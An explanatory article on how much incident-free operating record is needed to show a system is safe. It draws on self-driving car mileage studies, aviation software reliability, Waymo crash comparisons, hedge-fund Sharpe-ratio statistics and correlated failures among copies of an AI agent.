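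Failing the zero-incident test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is unsafe. A regulator who bans every agent that has an incident in its first 300,000 tasks will ban most agents that are twice as safe as required.

### Miles without a death

The best-known calculation is about self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far these cars would have to drive without a failure to show that they fail no more often than human drivers. They used American drivers' failure rates for 2013 and assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

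| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

These figures also come from the rule of three, with miles in place of tasks. Deaths require about 70 times as many miles as injuries because they are about 70 times rarer. A few million miles would be enough for injuries and crashes if the cars had none, so quoting only the 275 million miles can give the wrong impression that road testing shows nothing.

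The cars are unlikely to drive that far without an incident. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two of which injured someone. With two injuries, the multiplier is 6.30, and the distance needed to support the human injury rate rises from 3.9 to 8.2 million miles. Even cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without causing a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore call their figures a lower bound. When they allow for failures, they find that the cars would have to drive 11 billion miles to show that they are 20% safer than people, as measured by deaths.

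The time needed is easier to reduce than the distance, because more cars can be driven at once. A fleet of 1,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in 15 months. Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis had driven almost two million miles by October 2026, less than 1% of that distance. The distance needed also depends on the chosen confidence level, which is 95% here. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

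Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that a likely safety target for self-driving cars is stricter, at one death per 10 billion miles. Supporting a claim that the cars meet this target would take 30 billion miles without a death, which the fleet of 100 would need almost 1,400 years to drive.

### Rates too low to show by testing

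Aircraft engineers faced this difficulty decades before the makers of self-driving cars did. The usual requirement for a critical system on a civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the requirement takes three billion hours of operation without a catastrophic failure.

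Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test ultrareliable software, which they define as software that fails less than once in 10 million hours. Their main example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testers would have to wait for three failures to tell this system from one ten times worse, with a 5% chance of rejecting the good system and about a 1% chance of accepting the bad one. That would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

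Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long runs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because frequent bugs show up first. The ones that remain are rare, and removing a rare bug improves the program very little. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and showing that it hasn't takes another long run without failures.

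Faster testing helps more, at least for some systems. A flight controller handles about ten inputs a second, so testing it at the speed of real use takes Butler and Finelli's million years. If a program handled only one input a day and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, the same assurance would take 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli don't expect this to make enough testing practical for flight software, because slower systems usually do more work per input and testers also have to check whether each output is right. Faster testing is more promising for AI agents, since developers can run thousands of copies at once, but the supply of realistic tasks and the effort of checking the results limit how much they can test.

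Engineers can also combine several programs. Suppose three teams each write a version of the same program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, that is about one system failure per 100 million hours, a rate calculated without testing the combined system directly. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to observe the combined system for as long as they would a single program. The same caution applies when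 a second AI model checks an AI agent's actions, especially if the two models had similar training.

Littlewood and Strigini use a forecast to show the limits of testing. Someone who starts with no particular opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours without one. By that reasoning, the software agent has an even chance of completing its next 30,000 tasks without an incident, but only a 9% chance of completing the next 300,000. They admit that starting with no opinion is unrealistic. But someone who believes after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of lasting another million must have thought its chances were nearly that good before the test began.

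Extremely reliable systems can still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that were reportedly out of action for no more than three minutes a year, which people knew because many copies had been in use. They argue that nobody can establish such reliability by testing a system before it goes into service. Their argument has held up well, and almost 30 years later Zhao and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. Standards bodies have accepted it too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software it covers but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

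Engineers can instead design the whole installation so that no single program has to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not let anyone assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more protection therefore had to get it from a separate safety mechanism. The software agent's record already supports a rate of 1 in 10,000. If a separate safeguard stopped nine out of ten of the agent's incidents, the combination would meet the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000. Showing that the safeguard is that good requires it to stop 29 out of 29 realistic test incidents.

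## Testing whether a system is safer than a benchmark

Many public claims about AI safety are comparisons. A robotaxi company says that its cars crash less often than human drivers, or a developer says that a new agent causes fewer incidents than the old one. The test is the same as before, except that the benchmark's incident rate replaces the tolerable rate. An organisation can set a tolerable rate well above the rate it expects from its agent, but it can't choose the benchmark's rate. If the new agent is only slightly better than the old one, the record has to be long enough to distinguish two similar rates.

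### Small differences need long records

Let λ_0 be the benchmark rate and λ_alt the rate that we think the new system really has. Kalra and Paddock calculate the exposure needed as

n = λ_alt × ((z_(1−α) + z_(1−β)) / (λ_0 − λ_alt))^2

Here α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and the two *z* values are numbers of standard errors. After *n* miles, the estimated rate has a standard error of √(λ_alt/*n*). To pass at the 5% level, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors below the benchmark. If the true rate is exactly that far below, the estimate will be too high half the time, so the power is only 50%. The power rises to 80% if the true rate is another 0.842 standard errors lower. Setting the gap between the benchmark and the true rate equal to 2.487 standard errors and solving for *n* gives the formula.

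Kalra and Paddock apply it to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

| True improvement on human drivers | Power | Miles needed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Deaths expected with the safer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 5 billion | 54 | 43 |
| 20% | 80% | 11 billion | 124 | 99 |
| 5% | 80% | 215 billion | 2,350 | 2,230 |

Cutting the improvement to a quarter of its size multiplies the required distance by 19, mostly because the formula squares the gap. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need nearly 10,000 years to drive the distance in the last row. Cars that never killed anyone would need only 275 million miles.

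The formula somewhat underestimates the distance needed. It calculates the passing mark from the safer cars' standard error, and using the benchmark's standard error instead raises the 11 billion miles to about 13 billion. It also relies on a bell curve, which Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 failures. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives a distance in which human drivers would cause fewer than two deaths. This is too short, because even cars with no deaths would have to cover a distance in which human drivers would cause three.

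Suppose the software agent's old version is known to cause 1 incident per 100,000 tasks, and the new version's true rate is 20% lower. A test with an 80% chance of detecting this improvement would take about 12 million tasks, or 113 years at 300 tasks a day.

### When the benchmark is an estimate too

The formula is for a *one-sample test*, which assumes the benchmark is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that the human death rate isn't known exactly, because it comes from a single year's data and changes over time. For injuries and crashes, the number that go unreported is also unknown. A *two-sample test* allows for chance in both the system's record and the benchmark's, so it needs more exposure.

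Suppose the old agent caused five incidents in 500,000 tasks, and the new one has completed 300,000 without any. If the old agent's true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the new agent would just pass at the 5% level. But the old agent may have been unlucky. If both agents had the same rate, each of the five incidents would have had a 62.5% chance of being the old agent's, because it did 62.5% of all the tasks. The chance that all five would be the old agent's is 0.625^5, or 9.5%, so the new agent doesn't pass. It would need about 410,000 tasks without an incident.

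A larger benchmark record adds little precision once it contains many more incidents than the new system's record. For two records with *a* and *b* incidents, the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), which depends mostly on the smaller count. Waymo, the robotaxi company, makes this point in response to people who think its mileage is tiny compared with the billions of miles that people drive. Adding more human miles would hardly narrow its confidence intervals.

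### Showing that a system is not much worse

A *non-inferiority test* sets a weaker requirement. Its null hypothesis is that the new system is worse than the benchmark by at least some margin, so a system passes if the data rule that out. Kalra and Paddock suggest it for a society that expects self-driving cars to be better than human drivers but would accept them if they were at most slightly worse.

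In the formula, a 10% margin raises λ_0 by 10%. For cars that are actually 20% safer, this cuts the test distance needed from 11 billion miles to 5 billion. For cars that are 5% safer, it falls from 215 billion to 24 billion. But the test then allows a 5% chance of accepting cars with a fatality rate 10% higher than that of human drivers. If such cars had done all the driving in the United States in 2013, there would have been about 3,300 more deaths than the 32,719 that occurred. The organisation should choose the margin before it sees the data, because almost any system would pass with a large enough margin.

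### Fifty million miles without a driver

Robotaxis now have a long enough record for some of these comparisons. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and covers only Waymo because other companies don't publish enough mileage.

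The researchers first had to make the two crash counts comparable. Federal rules at the time made robotaxi companies report any physical contact, while people often don't tell the police about even serious damage. So they read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes on public roads and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes, or 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

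Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 on the same kinds of road. At the human rate, there would have been about 203 crashes over that distance.

The standard deviation of a Poisson count is roughly its square root, which is 8 for 64 crashes. Going 1.96 standard deviations either way gives a two-sided 95% interval of 48 to 80 crashes, and the exact Poisson calculation gives 49 to 82. Dividing by the mileage gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles, far below the human rate. The study's own interval for the rate ratio is 0.25 to 0.40, so Waymo's rate was 60% to 75% lower. The human count of about 900,000 crashes adds almost nothing to the width of the ratio's interval.

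The decision about which crashes to count matters far more than chance here.

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the company reported | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| "Yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row isn't a fair comparison because it counts every scrape a robotaxi had but only those human crashes that reached the police. The second row depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were worth reporting. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes they excluded involved the police anyway. If we add 16% of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes back in, its rate is still 44% below the human one. The difference would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308.

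In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar rule to the same kind of crash descriptions. It classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the researchers' 22%. Raising Waymo's 64 crashes in proportion would leave its rate about 61% below the benchmark. However, both methods rely on descriptions that the companies wrote. Of the crashes where the company named a police agency elsewhere in its report, the model classed 46% as not reportable because the description didn't mention the police.

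### Cities with too few crashes

The results vary widely between cities, and the intervals in this table show how much of that variation could be chance. They are exact 95% Poisson intervals for Waymo's count, with the human rate taken as known.

| City | Waymo miles | Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 131 | 76% lower | 66% to 84% lower |
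| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 38 | 35% lower | 4% to 58% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 21 | 71% lower | 37% to 89% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 1.9 | 4% higher | 87% lower to 3.7 times as high |

Austin had too few crashes for its result to be interpreted. Waymo had two there, and human drivers would have had 1.9, but news reports such as ConsumerAffairs (2026) listed the result alongside those for other cities. The six crashes in Los Angeles are enough to show that Waymo's rate was lower, but not how much lower. The San Francisco result is barely statistically significant.

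Splitting the record by type of crash can leave too few crashes to tell whether the system is safer. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Two crashes were enough to show a large difference in how often Waymo rear-ended another vehicle, because human drivers would have had about 22.

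### Waymo's own figures

Waymo (2026) announced results in September covering 271 million driverless miles through June. Its data site gives rates and percentage differences, which we can use to estimate counts.

| Crash outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
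| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large. By the RAND formula, showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate with 80% power takes 161 million miles, so Waymo would have had enough miles even if its cars were only that much better than people.

The gap was already visible in a much shorter record. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles through October 2023, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, that is three crashes where human drivers would have had 20. The reduction was 85%, with an interval of roughly 56% to 97%. With nearly 40 times as many miles, the estimate has hardly changed but is far more precise.

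### Deaths

Waymo doesn't give a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. At RAND's death rate for human drivers, 271 million miles would result in just under three deaths. Even if nobody had died, the record would have fallen just short of showing with 95% confidence that the cars were safer, because cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of driving that far without a death.

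Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars by late August 2026, none of them considered Waymo's fault. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes one in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding SUV ran into a line of vehicles that included an empty Waymo stopped at a red light, and one person died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, near Phoenix, died after he hit the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a car park and another car then struck him. The third death was in Dallas in August 2026, when a driver hit a pedestrian, whose body struck an empty Waymo. Waymo's figures don't include the Dallas crash, which happened outside the five areas they cover and after the June cut-off.

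That leaves two deaths in the 271 million miles. Cars as deadly as RAND's average driver would have a 43% chance of causing two or fewer deaths in that distance, so this comparison shows very little about whether the cars are safer.

RAND's rate covers all roads, though, and freeways have fewer deaths per mile than city streets. The IIHS study left out freeways and found 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This rate counts vehicles instead of deaths, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. That is the right unit for Waymo because its two fatal crashes each involved one of its cars. At this rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. The chance of two or fewer is 6.3%, just above the 5% level. Waymo would pass the test at a total of about 286 million miles if it had no further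 fatal crash, and at its recent pace it would have reached that distance within a month. But choosing the test date because the result is about to become significant would weaken the test, just as extending a failed one does.

Counting only crashes that were Waymo's fault would bring its total to zero, but the benchmark would then have to count only crashes that were the human driver's fault. If human drivers were at fault in half of their fatal crashes, the expected number would fall from six to three, and zero would again be borderline significant.

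### Which human drivers?

The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that beating this average doesn't make a car safe, and that it is equally legitimate to compare the car with how well a person *could* drive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are now. It does use an attentive, sober driver as a standard in simulations, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

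A rough calculation suggests that Waymo's crash rate would still be lower than the human rate under a stricter benchmark. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If we removed the sum of these shares, 53.5%, from all human crashes but kept all the miles, the human rate in the IIHS study would fall from 4.06 to 1.89 per million miles, and Waymo's 1.28 would still be 32% lower. This probably removes too many crashes, since alcohol plays a smaller part in minor ones.

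Another stricter benchmark is drivers of the latest cars, which have better safety equipment. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), an insurance study over 25.3 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest cars.

Where people drive makes a bigger difference to the benchmark. For San Francisco, the IIHS study gives a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's site gives 6.71. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, which multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, while the IIHS benchmark includes Oakland and other surrounding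 areas. Waymo's method matches its cars' driving better, but it also produces a result more favorable to Waymo, a 90% reduction in San Francisco instead of 76%.

Under-reporting matters less for the overall result. Without the correction for it, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The IIHS researchers didn't make this correction and still found 81% fewer injury crashes, partly because they left some minor injuries out of Waymo's count.

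Speed is harder to adjust for because nobody has data on human mileage by speed limit. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Lower speeds make serious injuries less likely, so some of Waymo's advantage may come from driving on slower streets. Weighting by location should account for part of this difference, but it doesn't adjust for the time of day. This may understate Waymo's advantage, since 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human crashes, and crash rates are higher late at night.

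Robotaxis also often drive with nobody inside to get hurt. About half of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had no occupants. Jang compared driverless cars from several companies with human drivers and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a fairly severe crash injures someone. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag deployments is also 82%, which is good evidence that empty seats explain only a small part of the result.

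Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has since had trouble. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a robotaxi that took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo's injury rate wouldn't include this crash even on a city street, because nothing touched the Waymo. The company excludes such crashes to match police data, which also leave out a human driver's vehicle if nothing touched it. This is fair if robotaxis and people are equally likely to cause crashes between other vehicles, but a car that tends to stop in odd places may cause more of them. California later barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents, and the company suspended freeway driving everywhere,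 according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

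## What the statistics of investment records add

Investors also have to judge short records. A pension scheme considering a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund that can bet on falling prices as well as rising ones, may have only three years of monthly returns. A manager with no skill can easily have three good years. Financial economists have worked out how long a record must be before luck stops being a good explanation, and how a bad fund can look excellent for years. Much of this work also applies to incident-free records, although one difference between returns and incidents limits how far the methods apply.

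### The Sharpe ratio and its standard error

Investors usually summarise a record with the *Sharpe ratio*, which William Sharpe introduced in 1966. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly, what cash earns), divided by the standard deviation of that return. A fund that beats cash by 10 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. If the manager borrows money to double every bet, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the ratio stays the same.

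The ratio depends on the period over which we measure returns. The average annual return is 12 times the average monthly return, but the standard deviation is only √12 times as large if the months are independent. An annual ratio of 1 therefore corresponds to a monthly ratio of 1/√12, or 0.289.

The true ratio is unknown, just like the true incident rate, and a fund's record only estimates it. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far off the estimate is likely to be. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, a ratio *S* measured over *T* periods has a standard error of

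√((1 + *S*²/2) / *T*)

Most of this error comes from the average return. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by √*T*, and the Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation, which leaves 1/√*T*. The rest comes from the standard deviation, which is also an estimate and contributes *S*/√(2*T*). If returns are normally distributed, the two errors are independent, so their squares add up to the expression under the root.

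For a fund with an annual ratio of 1 and 36 monthly returns, *S* is 0.289 and the standard error is 0.17 in monthly terms, or 0.59 in annual terms after multiplying by √12. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 2.15, so after three years the fund could be excellent or slightly worse than cash.

*S* and *T* must use the same unit of time. Someone who combined the annual ratio of 1 with 36 months would get a standard error of 0.20, about a third of the correct figure, and wrongly conclude that the fund is almost certainly good.

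### How many years a fund needs

The null hypothesis is that the fund's true average return is no better than cash. If the true ratio is zero, the standard error is 1/√*T*, so the measured ratio *S* is *S*√*T* standard errors above zero. As Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019) point out in *Testing Sharpe ratio*, *S*√*T* is the ordinary *t*-statistic that researchers in many fields use to test an average. The fund passes at the one-sided 5% level if *S*√*T* exceeds 1.645, which takes 2.7/*S*² years when *S* is an annual ratio.

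| Annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed if the fund's record shows this ratio | Years needed for 80% power if this is the true ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Halving the ratio makes the required record four times as long, for the same reason that a small improvement on human drivers takes many miles to show. A fund whose true ratio is 1 has only an even chance of passing after 2.7 years. The last column gives the record needed for an 80% chance, replacing 1.645 with 2.487, as in the power calculation for self-driving cars.

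*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists five common mistakes in reporting Sharpe ratios. One is neglecting statistical power and minimum record length. The others are quoting a ratio without testing its significance, assuming that returns are independent and normally distributed, misreading *p*-values, and ignoring how many strategies someone tried before picking the best one. The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the last of these.

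### Funds with occasional large losses

Investment returns rarely follow a bell curve. Many hedge funds make small gains in most months and occasionally have a large loss. Statisticians describe this pattern with two numbers. *Skewness* is zero for a symmetric distribution and negative if the extreme results are mostly losses. *Kurtosis* measures how much of the variation comes from extreme results, and is 3 for a bell curve.

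Negative skewness makes a Sharpe ratio less reliable because the errors in its two parts stop being independent. If a record happens to contain no large loss, the average return is too high and the standard deviation is too low, and both errors raise the ratio. If the record contains more than its share of losses, both errors lower it. In *The Sharp Razor*, López de Prado gives a version of the standard error that allows for this. The 1 + *S*²/2 in Lo's formula becomes

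*V* = 1 − (skewness × *S*) + ((kurtosis − 1)/4 × *S*²)

For a bell curve, with skewness 0 and kurtosis 3, this is 1 + *S*²/2 again.

Bailey and López de Prado (2012), in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, used this to calculate the *minimum track record length*, the shortest record that shows that a fund's ratio is above some benchmark *S*\*. The measured ratio has to exceed the benchmark by 1.645 standard errors. With *n* returns, and *n* − 1 in place of *n* as a small-sample adjustment, that means

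*S* − *S*\* = 1.645 × √(*V* / (*n* − 1))

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 1 + *V* × (1.645 / (*S* − *S*\*))²

For a fund with a measured annual ratio of 1, or 0.289 a month, and a benchmark of zero, the squared term is 32.5. If the returns are bell-shaped, *V* is 1.04 and the fund needs a record of about 35 months. If they have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, *V* is 1.76 and the fund needs about 58 months. The average return and standard deviation are the same in both cases, but the second requires almost two more years because occasional large losses make the ratio harder to measure.

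The benchmark matters even more. The fund with bell-shaped returns would need 11.4 years to show that its ratio is above 0.5, about four times as long as it would need to show that it beats cash. *The Sharp Razor* includes these calculations for 32 hedge fund indexes, each an average of many funds of one type.

| Type of hedge fund | Measured annual ratio | Years needed to show a ratio above 0 | Years needed to show a ratio above 0.5 |
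|---|---|---|---|
| Macro (bets on economies and currencies) | 1.32 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Emerging markets, global | 0.89 | 4.6 | 23 |
| Emerging markets, Latin America | 0.60 | 8.8 | 323 |
| Technology shares | 0.23 | 50 | no length is enough |

Only nine of the 32 indexes had a record long enough and good enough to show a ratio above 0.5. The Latin American funds had ratios above 0.5, but by so little that proving it would take centuries of data.

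### A disagreement about skewness

The 58 months depend on a choice that López de Prado and his co-authors have since changed. The 2012 formula calculates the standard error as if the fund's true ratio were the one in its record. A significance test normally calculates it as if the null hypothesis were true. The working paper *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (2026) does the same, according to skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections*, a set of notes that implements the paper in code. If the null hypothesis is that the true ratio is zero, the skewness and kurtosis terms are multiplied by zero and disappear, so both of the funds above need about 32 months.

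The choice of formula can change whether a record is long enough. Both versions use the example of a fund with 24 monthly returns, an annual ratio of about 1.6, a skewness of −2.4 and a kurtosis of 10. The old formula requires about 35 months to show that this fund beats cash, so its record is too short. The new formula requires 13 months if the returns are independent, and 19.5 after correcting for correlation between one month and the next, so the same record is long enough.

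The newer method follows the logic of significance testing more closely, but it still assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when returns are lopsided and the record is short. A more exact approximation suggests that a fund no better than cash, with a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, would pass the simple test after 32 months roughly 10% of the time instead of 5%. Requiring 58 months for a ratio of 1 brings the false positive rate back below 5%. An investor who worries more about hidden losses than about turning away good managers should probably keep the longer requirement.

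*The Sharp Razor* also describes the result of the first version misleadingly, as a 91% probability that the fund in the example has a true ratio above zero. That figure is one minus a *p*-value, so it measures how unusual the record would be for a manager without skill. Treating it as the probability of skill is one of the five mistakes on the 2026 list. The notes on skills.sh show how large the difference can be. If one strategy in ten is good, and the test has a 5% significance level and 59% power, 43% of the strategies that pass are worthless.

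### Measuring more often

A manager with a three-year record has 36 monthly returns or about 750 daily ones. It is tempting to think that the daily returns provide 20 times as much evidence. *The Sharp Razor* gives the minimum record for showing that a fund with a measured ratio of 1 beats cash, assuming bell-shaped returns:

| Returns measured | Minimum record |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 2.90 years |
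| Weekly | 2.75 years |
| Daily | 2.71 years |

Switching from monthly to daily returns shortens the record needed by about ten weeks, because the average return depends only on the fund's starting and ending values. If $100 grew to $130 in three years, we learn nothing more about whether $130 was typical by dividing those years into smaller steps. Daily data do give a much better estimate of the standard deviation, with an error of about 3% over three years compared with 12% for monthly data. But most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the average return, so the standard error of an annual ratio of 1 falls only from 0.59 to 0.58.

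Dividing an incident-free record into smaller pieces doesn't help either. If each of the software agent's 30,000 tasks took 200 responses from the underlying model, the organisation could count six million responses without an incident. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of one incident per two million responses, which at 200 responses per task is still one incident per 10,000 tasks. Similarly, 60 clean months give a bound of 5% a month, and the 1,826 days in them give a bound of 0.16% a day, which adds up to 5% a month.

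Bailey and López de Prado recommend measuring funds with lopsided returns frequently, as long as the returns stay independent, because more observations help reveal the shape of the distribution. If a fund is measured so often that one return predicts the next, the formula counts repeated information as new.

### Returns that move together

Multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to get an annual one is only correct if one month's return doesn't tend to resemble the last. Lo found that hedge fund returns often do have this tendency, called *serial correlation*. It made the √12 method overstate one fund's annual ratio by as much as 65%, and correcting for it changed the ranking of funds dramatically.

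Benhamou and colleagues give a formula for the case in which the correlation between months fades steadily as the gap between them grows. If the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.2, the usual method overstates the annual ratio by 20%. If it is 0.5, the overstatement is 63%, close to Lo's worst case. This happens because good and bad months come in runs and cancel out less within a year, so the annual standard deviation is larger than √12 times the monthly one. One of the paper's propositions has the direction of the error backwards, but the formula is right.

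Such correlation is surprising, because a manager who could see that a good month was likely to follow would invest more, and competition among managers should remove the pattern. Getmansky, Lo and Makarov (2003), in *An Econometric Model of Serial Correlation and Illiquidity in Hedge Fund Returns*, examined several explanations, including changes in borrowing and the way managers earn their fees, and concluded that none was likely to produce correlations as large as those in the data. They propose instead that the correlation arises because many funds hold assets that are seldom traded. Without a current market price, a fund has to estimate what such an asset is worth, and the estimate tends to lag behind the asset's actual value.

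Suppose a fund reports half of each month's true return immediately and the other half a month later. It eventually reports all its gains and losses, so its average return is right. But its monthly standard deviation is 29% too low, its monthly Sharpe ratio is 41% too high, and its reported returns in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5. In a sample of about 900 hedge funds, Getmansky and colleagues found the strongest serial correlation in those with hard-to-sell assets, such as emerging market debt. After they corrected for smoothing, some of the most successful types of fund looked considerably less attractive. Most of this smoothing needn't be dishonest, though Getmansky and colleagues also cite evidence that some managers use their discretion over valuations to make results look better.

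Correlated returns also contain less information than independent ones. If neighbouring months have a correlation of *ρ*, and the correlation shrinks by that same factor with each further month, the variance of the average is about (1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be for independent months. The *effective sample size* is the number of months divided by this factor. For 36 months, it is 24 at a correlation of 0.2 and 12 at 0.5. At 0.5, a fund with a measured ratio of 1 would need about eight years to pass instead of 2.7.

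Returns can also be related through their volatility. Calm months tend to follow calm months, and turbulent months tend to follow turbulent ones, even when nobody can predict whether the next return will be a gain or a loss. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also changes the standard error, and that the usual bell-curve approximation works only if the returns meet certain conditions.

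### Copies of one model

This problem is worse for AI agents, because an organisation can run many copies of the same model at once. The copies have the same weaknesses, use the same tools and receive the same updates. If one copy makes a mistake, others are more likely to make the same mistake at around the same time.

For observations that come in groups of *m*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor called the *design effect*:

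1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between two observations in the same group. For rare incidents, it is roughly the chance that a second task in the group has an incident, given that the first one did. The same correction reduced the agent's 30,000 tasks to about 8,800 when they came in batches of 25 similar jobs.

Now suppose the group is a whole day's work. Each day, 300 copies of the model do the agent's 300 tasks, one each. If one task has an incident, each of the others that day has a 5% chance of having one too. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05, or about 16. The record of 30,000 tasks is therefore equivalent to about 1,900 independent tasks, and the upper bound on the incident rate is about 1 in 630 instead of 1 in 10,000.

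A simple model of what goes wrong gives almost the same answer. In this model, incidents happen only on bad days, such as after a faulty update, when each task has a 5% chance of an incident. With 300 tasks a day, a bad day would almost certainly produce at least one incident, so 100 days without an incident imply that there were no bad days. By the rule of three, at most 3% of days are then bad. Multiplying 3% by 5% gives an incident rate of at most 0.15%, or about 1 in 670 tasks.

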